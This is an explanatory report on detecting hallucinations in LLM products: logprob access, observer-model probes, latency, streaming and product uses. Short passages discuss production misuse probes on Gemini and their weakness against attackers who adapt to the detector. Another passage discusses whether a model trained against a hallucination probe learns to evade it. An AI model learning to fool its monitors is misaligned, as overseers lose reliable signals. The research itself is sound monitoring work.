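*OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, groups methods in the same way, by whether they need text, probabilities or hidden states.

Logprobs are easy to get from an open model. According to *Add scores output from TGI*, a discussion on Hugging Face's forum, the company's server software returns them when the developer changes one setting in the request. Hidden states take more work but not necessarily much storage. One layer of Llama 3.3 70B produces 8,192 numbers per token, or about 16 kilobytes at two bytes each, and the server can discard them once the probe has computed its score. Storing the hidden states from every layer takes much more space. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals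 into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), those from all 32 layers of a much smaller model took up 25 megabytes for an answer of at most 96 tokens.

Full access also makes a detector harder to maintain. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of hallucination detection, notes that detectors that use a model's internals are often tied to one architecture, layer or saved version of the model. Detectors that read only text can move from one model to another.

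### What the large providers release

Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that lets software written for OpenAI's models send requests to Claude. According to *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores requests for logprobs and always leaves their field in the response empty. The request still succeeds, so a developer who switches from OpenAI to Claude gets no error. If the product treats a missing uncertainty score as low uncertainty, its flags will disappear.

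In July 2025, Google promoted logprobs to developers as a way to build more reliable applications (Dong, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). That October, developers in the forum thread *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash had started rejecting requests for them overnight, with no announcement that they could find. One developer could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Pro through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported losing them on Vertex AI too, for Gemini 3 and 3.1.

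The developer J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether the missing logprobs were a bug or a decision. Someone, apparently a Google employee, replied that the service was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". The exchange dates from the summer of 2026 or later, since Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July.

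Google is less clear about whether Gemini 4 returns logprobs. Google Cloud's guide to moving to the new models lists settings that developers must remove, including the temperature and any request for more than one answer at a time, but it doesn't mention logprobs. A user reports in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that Google's newer API has no fields for requesting them. Developers should assume that Gemini 4 does not return logprobs unless a test request shows otherwise.

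Staying on an older model is only a temporary solution. Google limited Gemini 2.5 models to existing users in September 2026, and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* lists a 1 December notice announcing automatic routing for those models, which presumably means newer models will answer the requests. Google began routing Gemini 3.7 Flash requests to 3.8 Flash on 8 October, eight weeks after releasing 3.7 Flash. Any threshold a developer had fitted to answers from 3.7 Flash then applied to answers from 3.8 Flash, although the developer had changed nothing.

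OpenAI's models still return logprobs, but only when they do not reason before answering. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for logprobs unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, which implies that they never return logprobs. The guide does not cover the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

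The rule was similar for the GPT-5 series. Developers who tested these models in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got logprobs from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. But asking for the probabilities of two or more candidate tokens often caused a server error on the later models. Without the other candidates, a developer has the logprob of the chosen token but can't compute entropy. The server error may be why Pawar and colleagues got only one candidate per token in their test of GPT-5.4.

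Turning reasoning off to get a warning signal can easily cause more errors than the signal helps users fix. Without reasoning, the small DeepSeek-R1 model that Cheng and colleagues tested got 45 out of 100 multiple-choice questions wrong, compared with 23 with reasoning. To make up for the lost accuracy, flags would have to catch 22 of those 45 errors, and users would have to correct all 22. Turning reasoning off makes more sense for simple tasks, such as copying a date from a document, where reasoning adds little.

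### Why providers hold the numbers back

None of the three providers gives a reason in these documents. OpenAI's error message for some models reads only "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", and the reply on Google's forum just confirms a decision.

Providers may withhold logprobs for security. Research in 2024 showed that detailed probability outputs can leak some information about a model's weights, which providers treat as trade secrets. Providers may also want to prevent *distillation*, in which a competitor trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs. A list of probabilities for each token gives the competitor more information to train on than the text alone. But no provider cites distillation as a reason for withholding logprobs, so this motive is an inference.

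Providers may also have dropped logprobs as part of a broader simplification. Anthropic and Google have restricted the temperature setting on their newer models too, and Google Cloud's guide explains that the model "manages its own sampling for optimal results". Logprobs are less informative after long reasoning, so providers may see little point in supporting them.

If providers withhold the probabilities because they worry about leaks, they might still release a single coarse score per phrase, which would contain far less information. If they just want a simpler service, they might change their minds if enough customers ask.

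### Asking the model, once or many times

A developer who gets only text can ask the model how confident it is. This works with every provider and adds little cost, but it performed poorly on long answers when Obeso and colleagues tested it with two Llama models. Rathmayr and colleagues later compared asking a model with reading its hidden states, using four open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each model read an answer and its source documents. When the researchers asked whether any part of the answer was unsupported, the probability of "yes" had an AUC of 0.42 to 0.73. Probes on the same models' hidden states reached 0.88 to 0.89.

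The comparison puts asking a model at some disadvantage, because the researchers did not adapt their single prompt to each model. Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.42 is worse than guessing, which suggests that the prompt did not work as intended. Commercial models are also far larger and might judge better.

*Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) describes a way to improve the answers to such questions. An open model picks out the steps in the first model's reasoning that bear on the final answer, and the first model then states its confidence after seeing only those steps. This improved detection on all four benchmarks, for instance by about 8% for Qwen3-8B on questions about common misconceptions. The experiment used open models as stand-ins for closed ones, so the full reasoning was available, but real providers may withhold it. Anthropic's compatibility layer omits Claude's reasoning from the response,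 and its main API can return a summary of it.

The other option that needs only text is to ask the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree in meaning. The providers' restrictions make this awkward but possible. Anthropic's compatibility layer and Gemini 4 both return one answer per request, so ten answers take ten requests. Anthropic's newer models reject any temperature below 1, but the method still works there because Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1. On Gemini 4, the developer cannot control how much the answers vary.

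More seriously, *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) notes that sampling can miss errors that a model repeats in every sample, and that such errors were common with GPT-5.4. A company could pay for ten extra answers and still get no warning of these errors.

### An observer model in place of the original

An observer model avoids the access problem because it needs only the finished text. Obeso and colleagues had already found that probes lose little when they read text by another model. Rathmayr and colleagues developed the idea for products that answer from retrieved documents, in *Grounding Probes* (October 2026). Their method has three steps:

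1. An open model reads the documents, the question and the finished answer in one pass, without writing anything.
2. The program takes the hidden state of each token in the answer from a middle layer and averages them.
3. A linear probe turns the average into the probability that the answer contains something the documents do not support.

Reading only the second-to-last token, instead of averaging over the answer, lowered the AUC by at least 0.10. Reading the last token before the answer gave an AUC of about 0.52, as expected, since the observer hadn't processed any of the answer yet.

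The researchers also had to stop the probe from memorising its training data. The largest observer produces 5,120 numbers per token, and a probe with one weight per number reached an AUC of 0.9995 on the 15,090 training answers but only 0.80 on new ones. Compressing the numbers to 512 before training raised the AUC on new answers to 0.89. A stronger penalty on large weights worked about as well.

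The test set, from RAGTruth, had 2,700 answers by six models, and 34.9% of the answers contained unsupported content. The four observer models had AUCs of 0.879 to 0.894. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters, scored only 0.015 lower than the largest, so a developer doesn't need a large second model.

The results are less impressive when broken down by the model that wrote the answers. The table gives the AUC for the 14-billion-parameter observer, alone and averaged with LettuceDetect, a text classifier that looks for unsupported phrases.

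| Model that wrote the answers | Share with unsupported content | Observer probe | Probe and LettuceDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.811 | 0.872 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.2% | 0.824 | 0.858 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.0% | 0.865 | 0.904 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.0% | 0.916 | 0.934 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2% | 0.842 | 0.875 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.8% | 0.886 | 0.931 |
| All together | 34.9% | 0.894 | 0.924 |

The probe's average over the six models is 0.857, lower than the 0.894 for all the answers together. The combined figure includes easy comparisons, such as a bad answer from Mistral with a good one from GPT-4, which the probe can get right just by recognising the weaker model's style. A product that uses one model has no such comparisons, and its developer can expect a figure closer to 0.81 or 0.82 if the model is closed and fairly accurate.

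Percentages and thresholds also depend on the material. The expected calibration error was 0.073 to 0.088 over the whole test set but reached 0.121 on individual tasks. For thresholds, the researchers report the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

At a threshold of 0.5, the largest observer had an F1 score of 0.763 on all answers, but only about 0.40 on those by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. For example, a recall of 70% and a precision of 28% would give that lower score. On GPT-4's 450 answers, 42 of which had unsupported content, that would be about 29 correct flags and 76 false ones. Adding LettuceDetect raised the F1 score on the two GPT models' answers to between 0.56 and 0.58.

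Part of the problem is the threshold, which suited a test set where a third of the answers were bad. A developer could probably improve the result by choosing a new threshold, but would need labelled answers from the product's own model.

The probe works fairly well on models it wasn't trained on. Leaving one of the six models out of training changed the AUC by no more than about 0.02. However, all six models date from 2023, and the errors of current models may be harder to detect. The probe also transferred unevenly to HaluEval, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.94 on questions but only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. Even the higher figures may partly reflect wording.

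In an earlier study, *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) used observers of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and combined 18 kinds of measurement. The most informative was how much attention the observer gave to the source document. Their best systems had an AUC of 0.81 to 0.84 on RAGTruth, and observer size again made little difference. On a benchmark they had not trained on, the AUC fell to between 0.73 and 0.77. They attribute most of the drop to having cut source documents to 1,200 characters in training, when the new documents averaged about 3,000. A product's detector could get worse for the same reason if it is trained on short documents and deployed on long ones.

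For a product, the biggest limitation of *Grounding Probes* is that it gives one score for the whole answer. A developer can use that score to show a warning above a page of legal advice, but not to underline an invented date within it. The method also can't detect errors in the source documents, so the developer has to keep them up to date.

### Changing the model, or relying on the provider

A company can also move to an open model and run a probe on its hidden states. This gives the best signal on long answers, but the company may have to accept a less accurate model.

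Suppose a closed model gets 5 statements in 100 wrong and the best affordable open model gets 8 wrong. A probe that catches 70% of the open model's errors would flag 5.6 of them on average. If users correct half of those, 5.2 errors remain, slightly more than with the closed model and no flags. In general, the move reduces errors only if

recall × share of flagged errors that users correct > 1 − (closed model's error rate ÷ open model's error rate).

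Here the left side is 0.35 and the right side is 0.375. The calculation also ignores the correct statements that users would reject because of false flags. Moving to the open model is easier to justify if it is nearly as accurate on the product's questions, or if the company already needs an open model for another reason, such as keeping confidential documents on its own servers.

The provider is in the best position to compute a flag. It can train a probe on its own hidden states, update it with each new model version, and send a score with each phrase without revealing the probabilities. But a customer could not inspect the detector, and a provider has a commercial interest in not flagging its own answers too often. The provider can't easily calibrate one score for every customer's topics and documents, so each customer would still have to label a sample of answers.

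### How much computing each method needs

A linear probe on 8,192 numbers performs roughly 16,000 operations per token, half of them multiplications and half additions. A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 billion. The probe therefore increases the computation by about one part in 8.5 million.

The next table extends the comparison to a 300-token answer based on a 1,000-token document. It uses the same rule of two operations per parameter and leaves out the work of comparing tokens with each other, so the figures are approximate.

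| Task | Operations | Compared with writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on every token | 5 million | About a ten-millionth |
| Text classifier with 149 million parameters | 0.4 trillion | 1% |
| Observer model with 3 billion parameters | 8 trillion | 19% |
| Writing the answer with a 70B model | 42 trillion | – |
| Writing ten more answers | 420 trillion | 10 times |

The classifier in the table is the same size as the one in HaluGate, a detection system from the developers of vLLM, software that many companies use to run open models. HaluGate compares the answer with the documents or database results that the model received. It doesn't use an internal signal, so it also works with closed models, and it is fast enough to compete with a probe.

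vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes how HaluGate works. A first classifier decides whether the question calls for facts at all, so that the system doesn't check poems. A second reads the source, the question and the answer and marks each unsupported token. A third compares each marked phrase with the source and decides whether the source contradicts it, fails to mention it or supports it after all, in which case the system drops the flag. In vLLM's example, a database gives the Eiffel Tower's construction dates as 1887–1889 and its height as 330 metres, but the model writes "1950" and "500 meters". HaluGate marks both.

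The second classifier has an F1 score of only 59% by itself. According to vLLM, it misses nearly half of the hallucinations, and a third of its flags are false. The third step can remove false flags but can't add missing ones, so the complete system still misses nearly half. vLLM doesn't publish an F1 score for the three steps together. If the model answers from memory, HaluGate has nothing to compare the answer with and can only label it unverified.

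### Measured delays

Measured times fit the estimates, although the researchers used different models and machines.

| Method | Added time per answer | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on the model's own hidden states | 1.3–6.7 ms | Llama 2 7B, which took 4.33 s to write an answer |
| HaluGate | 76 ms (median) | All three classifiers |
| Observer probe | 60–198 ms | Observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters |
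| Another language model as judge | 0.5–5 s | vLLM's estimate |

The first row comes from Salehmohamed and colleagues, who timed 50 answers. Most of their probes were small neural networks rather than linear probes, and even the slowest added less than 0.2% to the time taken, so delay is hardly an obstacle once a developer has the hidden states. The best probe had an AUC of 0.86 on 5,000 test answers, which another language model had labeled.

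In *Grounding Probes*, nearly all the time goes into reading the text with the observer, and the probe itself takes less than half a millisecond. The researchers also ran the observer and LettuceDetect at the same time, on separate processors in the same machine. This took a third longer than running the slower of the two alone, a larger increase than they had expected.

vLLM also gives 162 milliseconds as the time that HaluGate stays under in 99% of cases. But this is exactly the sum of the corresponding times for the separate steps, so it may be a calculation rather than a measurement of the whole system. Long documents take longer, too. The second classifier alone needs about 125 milliseconds for 4,000 tokens of source text and 365 milliseconds for 16,000.

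Sampling several answers and comparing them takes seconds. A developer can request the samples at the same time as the answer the user sees, which shortens the wait but doesn't lower the cost. The comparison can't start until the slowest sample arrives, and a second model then has to judge which answers mean the same thing.

### Flags on text that is still arriving

Most chatbots show an answer while the model is still writing it, which is called *streaming*. A check that needs the complete answer therefore finishes after the user has read part of it, even if the check takes only 76 milliseconds. Writing an answer typically takes 5 to 30 seconds, according to vLLM. Someone who reads four words a second, or about five tokens, will have read 25 tokens if the answer takes 5 seconds to write and 150 if it takes 30. In a 300-token answer, that ranges from the first sentence to the first half.

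A probe on the model's own hidden states can score tokens as the model generates them. The model computes a token's hidden state when it reads that token back in to produce the next one, so the score is one token behind the text. At 60 tokens a second, the delay is 17 milliseconds. This let Obeso and colleagues stop an answer as soon as a token's score exceeded the threshold.

Salehmohamed and colleagues point out that a warning could come even earlier, because the hidden state that leads to a token exists before the token does. They didn't test whether a system could use this to prevent an error.

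Even a probe sometimes flags a phrase after the user has started reading it. In "born in 2002", only the final "02" may score highly, so the phrase first appears plain and then changes colour. A product can avoid this by displaying text a few tokens late, a delay users are unlikely to notice.

With an observer or a text classifier, the product can hold back and check one sentence at a time. If a sentence has 25 tokens and the check takes 0.1 seconds, the user waits about half a second for the first sentence from a fast model and 2.6 seconds from a slow one that generates 10 tokens a second. Later sentences add little or no delay, because even the slow model generates text twice as fast as the user reads. If the product held back the whole answer, the user would see an empty screen for 5 to 30 seconds.

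Checking each sentence separately takes more computing. An answer with twelve sentences needs twelve checks, and a classifier like HaluGate's has to reread the source each time, which comes to about a tenth of the computing needed to write the answer with a 70B model. An observer like the one Rathmayr and colleagues used reads from left to right, so it can store its work on the source and process only the new sentence. Accuracy is the greater uncertainty. The researchers tested their probe on finished answers, and its score is an average over all the answer's tokens, so nobody knows how well it would do on the first two sentences.

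When HaluGate finds an error, it can attach a warning to the response's headers, put a warning in the text, block the answer, or only record the problem. Headers are technical information that a server normally sends before any text. To list the answer's errors in a header, the server therefore has to hold back the entire answer, which rules out ordinary streaming. Blocking also rules it out, because the server can't recall a sentence that the user has already seen.

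A slow check is practical when a program writes a report overnight or drafts an email for someone to approve, because the check can finish before anyone acts on the text. The longer a model reasons before it answers, the less users will notice a check that adds a tenth of a second.

When a product shows text before checking it, the display should mark the text as unchecked. Otherwise an unchecked sentence looks the same as one that has passed the check, and a user may copy it in the seconds before the flag appears. A small "checking" label that disappears when the scores arrive would distinguish the two, though users could mistake its disappearance for proof that the text is correct.

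## What products do with the signal

A product can also use an uncertainty score without showing it to the user, for example to drop a weak suggestion or start a search. Most uses that companies have described publicly are of this kind. Delay matters less in these cases because nobody has to read a flag.

### Five uses of one score

Suppose a legal research assistant writes the answer about Riley v. California, and its detector estimates a 40% chance that "BlackBerry Curve 8330" is wrong. The software can show this score, leave out the phone's name, decline to answer, have the name checked, or only log the score.

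If the software underlines the phone in an answer, the lawyer reading it has to check that detail herself. Looking it up takes a few minutes, which are wasted if the flag is a false alarm. She might also delete a correct detail to be safe.

If the software withholds the name and writes "his phone" instead, the lawyer doesn't know that anything is missing. If the detail was right and she needed it, she is worse off but doesn't know to complain.

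If the software declines to answer, the lawyer at least knows to look elsewhere, but she also loses the parts that were right, such as the Supreme Court's unanimous ruling. When Obeso and colleagues used a probe to trigger refusals, Llama 3.3 70B lost more than half of its right answers. The company also loses customers if its assistant refuses too often.

If a search or a human reviewer checks the answer, the company pays for the check and the lawyer only has to wait. A search would probably find the Samsung Instinct, and the software could correct the answer before she reads it. Roy and colleagues see a narrow role for probes here, because a probe's score can be ready before the model writes its first word, early enough to start a search. They recommend combining the score with the output probabilities. However, a mistaken web page could lead the software to replace a correct detail with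 a false one.

If the software only logs the score, the lawyer gets the BlackBerry just as she would without a detector, and may put it in a court filing. Engineers can study the logged cases later and fix the cause. That helps future users, but the lawyer still suffers the consequences of an error that the company had reason to suspect.

Each use also needs its own threshold. If catching the error is worth 10 units and acting needlessly has the invented costs below, the cost rule for flags gives these results. Search is an exception to the rule because the company pays for it whether or not the phone is wrong.

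| Use | Cost | Worthwhile above | Expected gain at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.1 every time | 1% | 3.9 |
| Underline | 2 if needless | 17% | 2.8 |
| Withhold the detail | 5 if needless | 33% | 1.0 |
| Decline to answer | 30 if needless | 75% | −14.0 |

The figures assume that the search always finds the truth and that the lawyer acts on every underline. If she acts on only half of them, the gain from underlining falls to 1.4. A developer could also combine both uses, searching for everything above 1% and underlining only what the search fails to settle.

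### Hiding weak code suggestions

The best-documented use of token probabilities in a shipped product is in code completion. JetBrains makes code editors that suggest the next piece of code in grey text, which the programmer can accept with the Tab key. JetBrains' *AI Code Completion* (2025) describes a small filter, released in version 2024.1 of the editors, that shows or hides each suggestion. The filter uses the model's token scores and token entropy, along with the programmer's typing speed, the surrounding code, and whether the names in the suggestion refer to anything that exists. It runs on the programmer's machine in one or two milliseconds. The programmer doesn't see the score or any sign that a suggestion was hidden.

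JetBrains reports that in tests with early users, the filter raised the acceptance rate by about 50% and cut explicit cancellations by about 40%. The share of code that came from completion stayed steady.

A later paper by the company's own researchers, *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable on the last point. It compared programmers with and without a filter in live use. With the filter, the acceptance rate rose by between 33% and 48%, depending on the programming language, but the share of code that came from completion fell by between 10% and 14%. None of these falls was statistically significant, with 157 to 278 users per language, but the share fell in all three languages, and the researchers treat this as a drawback of filtering. The groups with the filter also had some fixed rules, such as hiding code that would not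 compile, which probably made the filter look slightly better than it was.

A rise in the acceptance rate is easy to misread. Suppose an editor shows 100 suggestions and the programmer accepts 30. A filter then hides 40 of them, including 3 that she would have accepted. She now accepts 27 out of 60, so her acceptance rate rises from 30% to 45%, but she gets a tenth less code from the tool. She may still prefer the filter, because she has 37 fewer distractions.

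Acceptance is also different from correctness. JetBrains trained the filter on what programmers did with past suggestions, so a faulty suggestion counted as good if they accepted it, and a sound one counted as bad if they rejected it because it came at a bad moment. JetBrains partly corrects for this by giving less weight to suggestions that programmers later edited or deleted, but a suggestion with a bug that nobody noticed still counts as a success.

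It is also unclear how much the token probabilities contributed to these results. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) tested a filter that used only the developer's behaviour in the editor, such as typing speed and movement between files, to decide whether to request a suggestion before the model wrote anything. Over four months of ordinary use, the acceptance rate for suggestions rose from 18.4% to 34.2%. The two products differ too much for a direct comparison, but a filter can evidently work well without any internal signal from the model.

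Hiding low-confidence suggestions is fairly safe in code completion because a programmer who gets no suggestion can type the code herself. Someone who asks a chatbot for the date of a court ruling can't supply the answer so easily.

When coding tools show a rating, it may measure something other than uncertainty. GitHub (2026) announced in May that its Copilot assistant would label its comments on proposed code changes as High, Medium or Low. The labels indicate how severe the problem is, not how likely Copilot is to be right about it, so a mistaken comment can be labeled High.

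### What chatbots and search engines show

Google's Gemini chatbot had a feature that looked like an uncertainty display. When users pressed a "double-check" button under an answer, Gemini coloured some of its statements. According to Google, green meant that Google Search had found content likely to be similar to the statement, and orange meant that it had found content likely to be different. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, an entry in its collection of interface examples, describes the colours as a visual expression of uncertainty.

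Gemini's colours came from a comparison with search results, not from an internal signal, so they could flag errors even when the model was confident. For example, if Gemini gave last year's benefit rate, a search could still find the new one. But the check ran only when the user pressed the button, and people who trust an answer have little reason to press it.

Google may have dropped Gemini's double-check feature in 2026. In May, an index of Google help pages still listed a page on viewing sources and double-checking responses. By October, Google's help page *View related sources from Gemini Apps* covered only sources and links, and some answers have neither. A search found no announcement of a removal, so Google may instead have kept the feature and stopped documenting it.

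Google Search withholds some AI answers. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search*, its AI-written summaries are designed to appear where the company has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". Google shows or withholds each summary as a whole, and when it withholds one, the user sees only that there is no summary. The confidence could come from the model's probabilities, but it could just as well come from the quality of the web pages or the type of question.

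Neither ChatGPT nor Gemini appears to show ordinary users a score for each statement based on the model's probabilities or hidden states. The evidence is thin, especially for ChatGPT. A search for such a display turned up August entries in OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), but they concern scheduled tasks and browsing on signed-in websites. A company can also test a display on some users without announcing it.

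The searches for confidence displays in ChatGPT and for hallucination probes in live products found no public field trial of probe flags shown to users. They could have missed one because they looked for products, not specifically for trials, and they did not cover Claude, Microsoft's Copilot chat, or software for transcription, translation and document processing. At least one chatbot company, Meta, has taken an interest in the question. Most of the researchers behind the indicator experiment by Warren and colleagues did the work there, but their participants rated screenshots, so it was not a field trial.

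### Probes in production for other purposes

Companies already run probes on live traffic to detect misuse and personal data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on using Gemini's hidden states to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

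The researchers got their best results by combining a probe with a language model. The system uses two thresholds:

1. If the probe's score is below the lower threshold, the request goes through.
2. If the score is above the upper threshold, the system treats the request as an attack.
3. If the score is in between, a language model reads the request and decides.

The language model had to read only about 8% of the requests, and together the probe and the language model made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of error were wide. A product could treat doubtful facts the same way, with a web search in place of the language model.

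Kramár and colleagues also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and that training on long prompts took more than ten times the resources. They solved much of this problem by having the probe take the highest score in the text instead of an average, so that a long harmless passage could not dilute the score of a short harmful one. Their techniques did little against attackers who adapt to the detector.

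The Japanese internet company Rakuten uses probes to find names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to its AI agents, so it can remove them before further processing. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) explains that the probes read the hidden states of a second, "observer" model, Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers asked the same Llama model to find the personal data, its F1 score was 51%, compared with 96% for the probe.

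Rakuten could not train on real customers' data, so the researchers trained the probes on invented messages. Probes on the raw hidden states lost much of their accuracy on real messages. Rakuten deployed a version that first converts each hidden state into 32,768 features, only a few of them active at a time, and this version kept considerably more of its accuracy. However, a small text classifier trained for the task found complete items equally well and did better when partial matches counted, so the task did not require hidden states.

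Speed and cost are not serious obstacles to using probes in products. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), from the company Reflection AI, reports a probe that scores every token of a very large model. With one extra processor and 64 simultaneous users, it slows the model's output by only 0.6%. At a threshold that flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93% of harmful passages, compared with 73% for a language model that read the text. *Undercurrent* (2026) offers free software for running probes on live answers. A developer can run a probe in step with the model, so that the probe can stop an answer, or alongside the model, only to observe. In a test with a small model, the slowdown was too small to distinguish from normal variation, but the test did not use the graphics processors that most products run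 on.

None of this is evidence that users would benefit from seeing a probe's score. Misuse is usually visible in the conversation, but whether a date is correct depends on facts outside it. In all of these systems, the software or the company acts on the score, so users don't have to interpret it.

| Product | Is the signal internal? | Who sees it | Published outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| JetBrains code filter, from 2024 | Partly | Nobody, since weak suggestions do not appear | Acceptance up 33–48%, completed code perhaps down |
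| GitHub Copilot review labels, 2026 | No sign of it | Programmers | None found |
| Gemini double-check, listed until at least May 2026 | No, it used search results | Users who pressed the button | None found |
| Google AI Overviews | Unknown | Nobody, since weak summaries do not appear | None found |
| Gemini misuse probes, by January 2026 | Yes | Google | Accuracy on test data |
| Rakuten personal-data probes, 2025 | Yes, from an observer model | Rakuten | F1 score of 96% |

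### Correcting the answer or warning the reader

The best argument for acting on the signal without showing it to users is that software can act while the model is still writing. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* tested this with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. One probe finds factual claims in the text, and another classifies each as a hallucination or not. When the second probe flags a claim, the model immediately writes a correction or retraction, then continues. The researchers also trained the model further, using additional probes to reward good corrections.

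On 999 test prompts, the complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of those 58 percentage points, about 12.5 came from repairs to individual claims and another 10 from the model being more cautious after training. The other 35 came from fewer errors in the text that followed a correction. For example, a model that has written that Riley carried a BlackBerry may go on to describe how the police got past the BlackBerry's password, and an early correction prevents those later errors. Underlining the BlackBerry claim can warn the reader, but it can't stop the model from adding false details based on that claim.

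The experiment also eases the worry that a model trained against a detector would learn to evade it. The researchers ran the probes on an unchanged copy of the model during training, so the model being trained could earn rewards only through what it wrote. Afterwards, the probes worked equally well on the trained model's hidden states. But this is a single result on a fairly small model, from a company that sells tools for studying the inside of models. Counting hallucinations also scores a withdrawn claim as a success, even though the reader still doesn't have the right fact, and it leaves out true statements that the system withdrew by mistake.

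In Do and Geyer's study, readers judged statements from AI-written biographies more accurately when the researchers removed the errors than when they highlighted them. But people had located those errors, and a probe would locate them less accurately. If an answer contained 40 details, 4 of them invented, a probe with 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate would delete on average 2.8 invented details and 3.6 true ones.

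The best argument for telling the user is that the product lacks information about what the reader knows or needs. The lawyer may have the police report on her desk and can check the detail about the phone in ten seconds. For a student who only wants the ruling, the phone doesn't matter. A hidden filter has to weigh errors the same way for both. It also leaves no trace, so outsiders can't measure how often it removes true statements, and the company may have little incentive to find out. With a visible flag, users can at least complain about false alarms.

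This argument is weak for doubts that the software can resolve. If a search finds court records naming a Samsung Instinct, the product should correct the phone's name, and nobody gains much from learning that the model first wrote "BlackBerry". The argument is much stronger when the search finds nothing, because deleting the detail might remove a true fact that is hard to find online, and leaving it unmarked would hide a doubt that the company has already paid to investigate.

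A flag that remains after such a search is also more likely to be right, and the product can give a reason for it. The lawyer learns more from "No source found for this phone" than from a coloured word.
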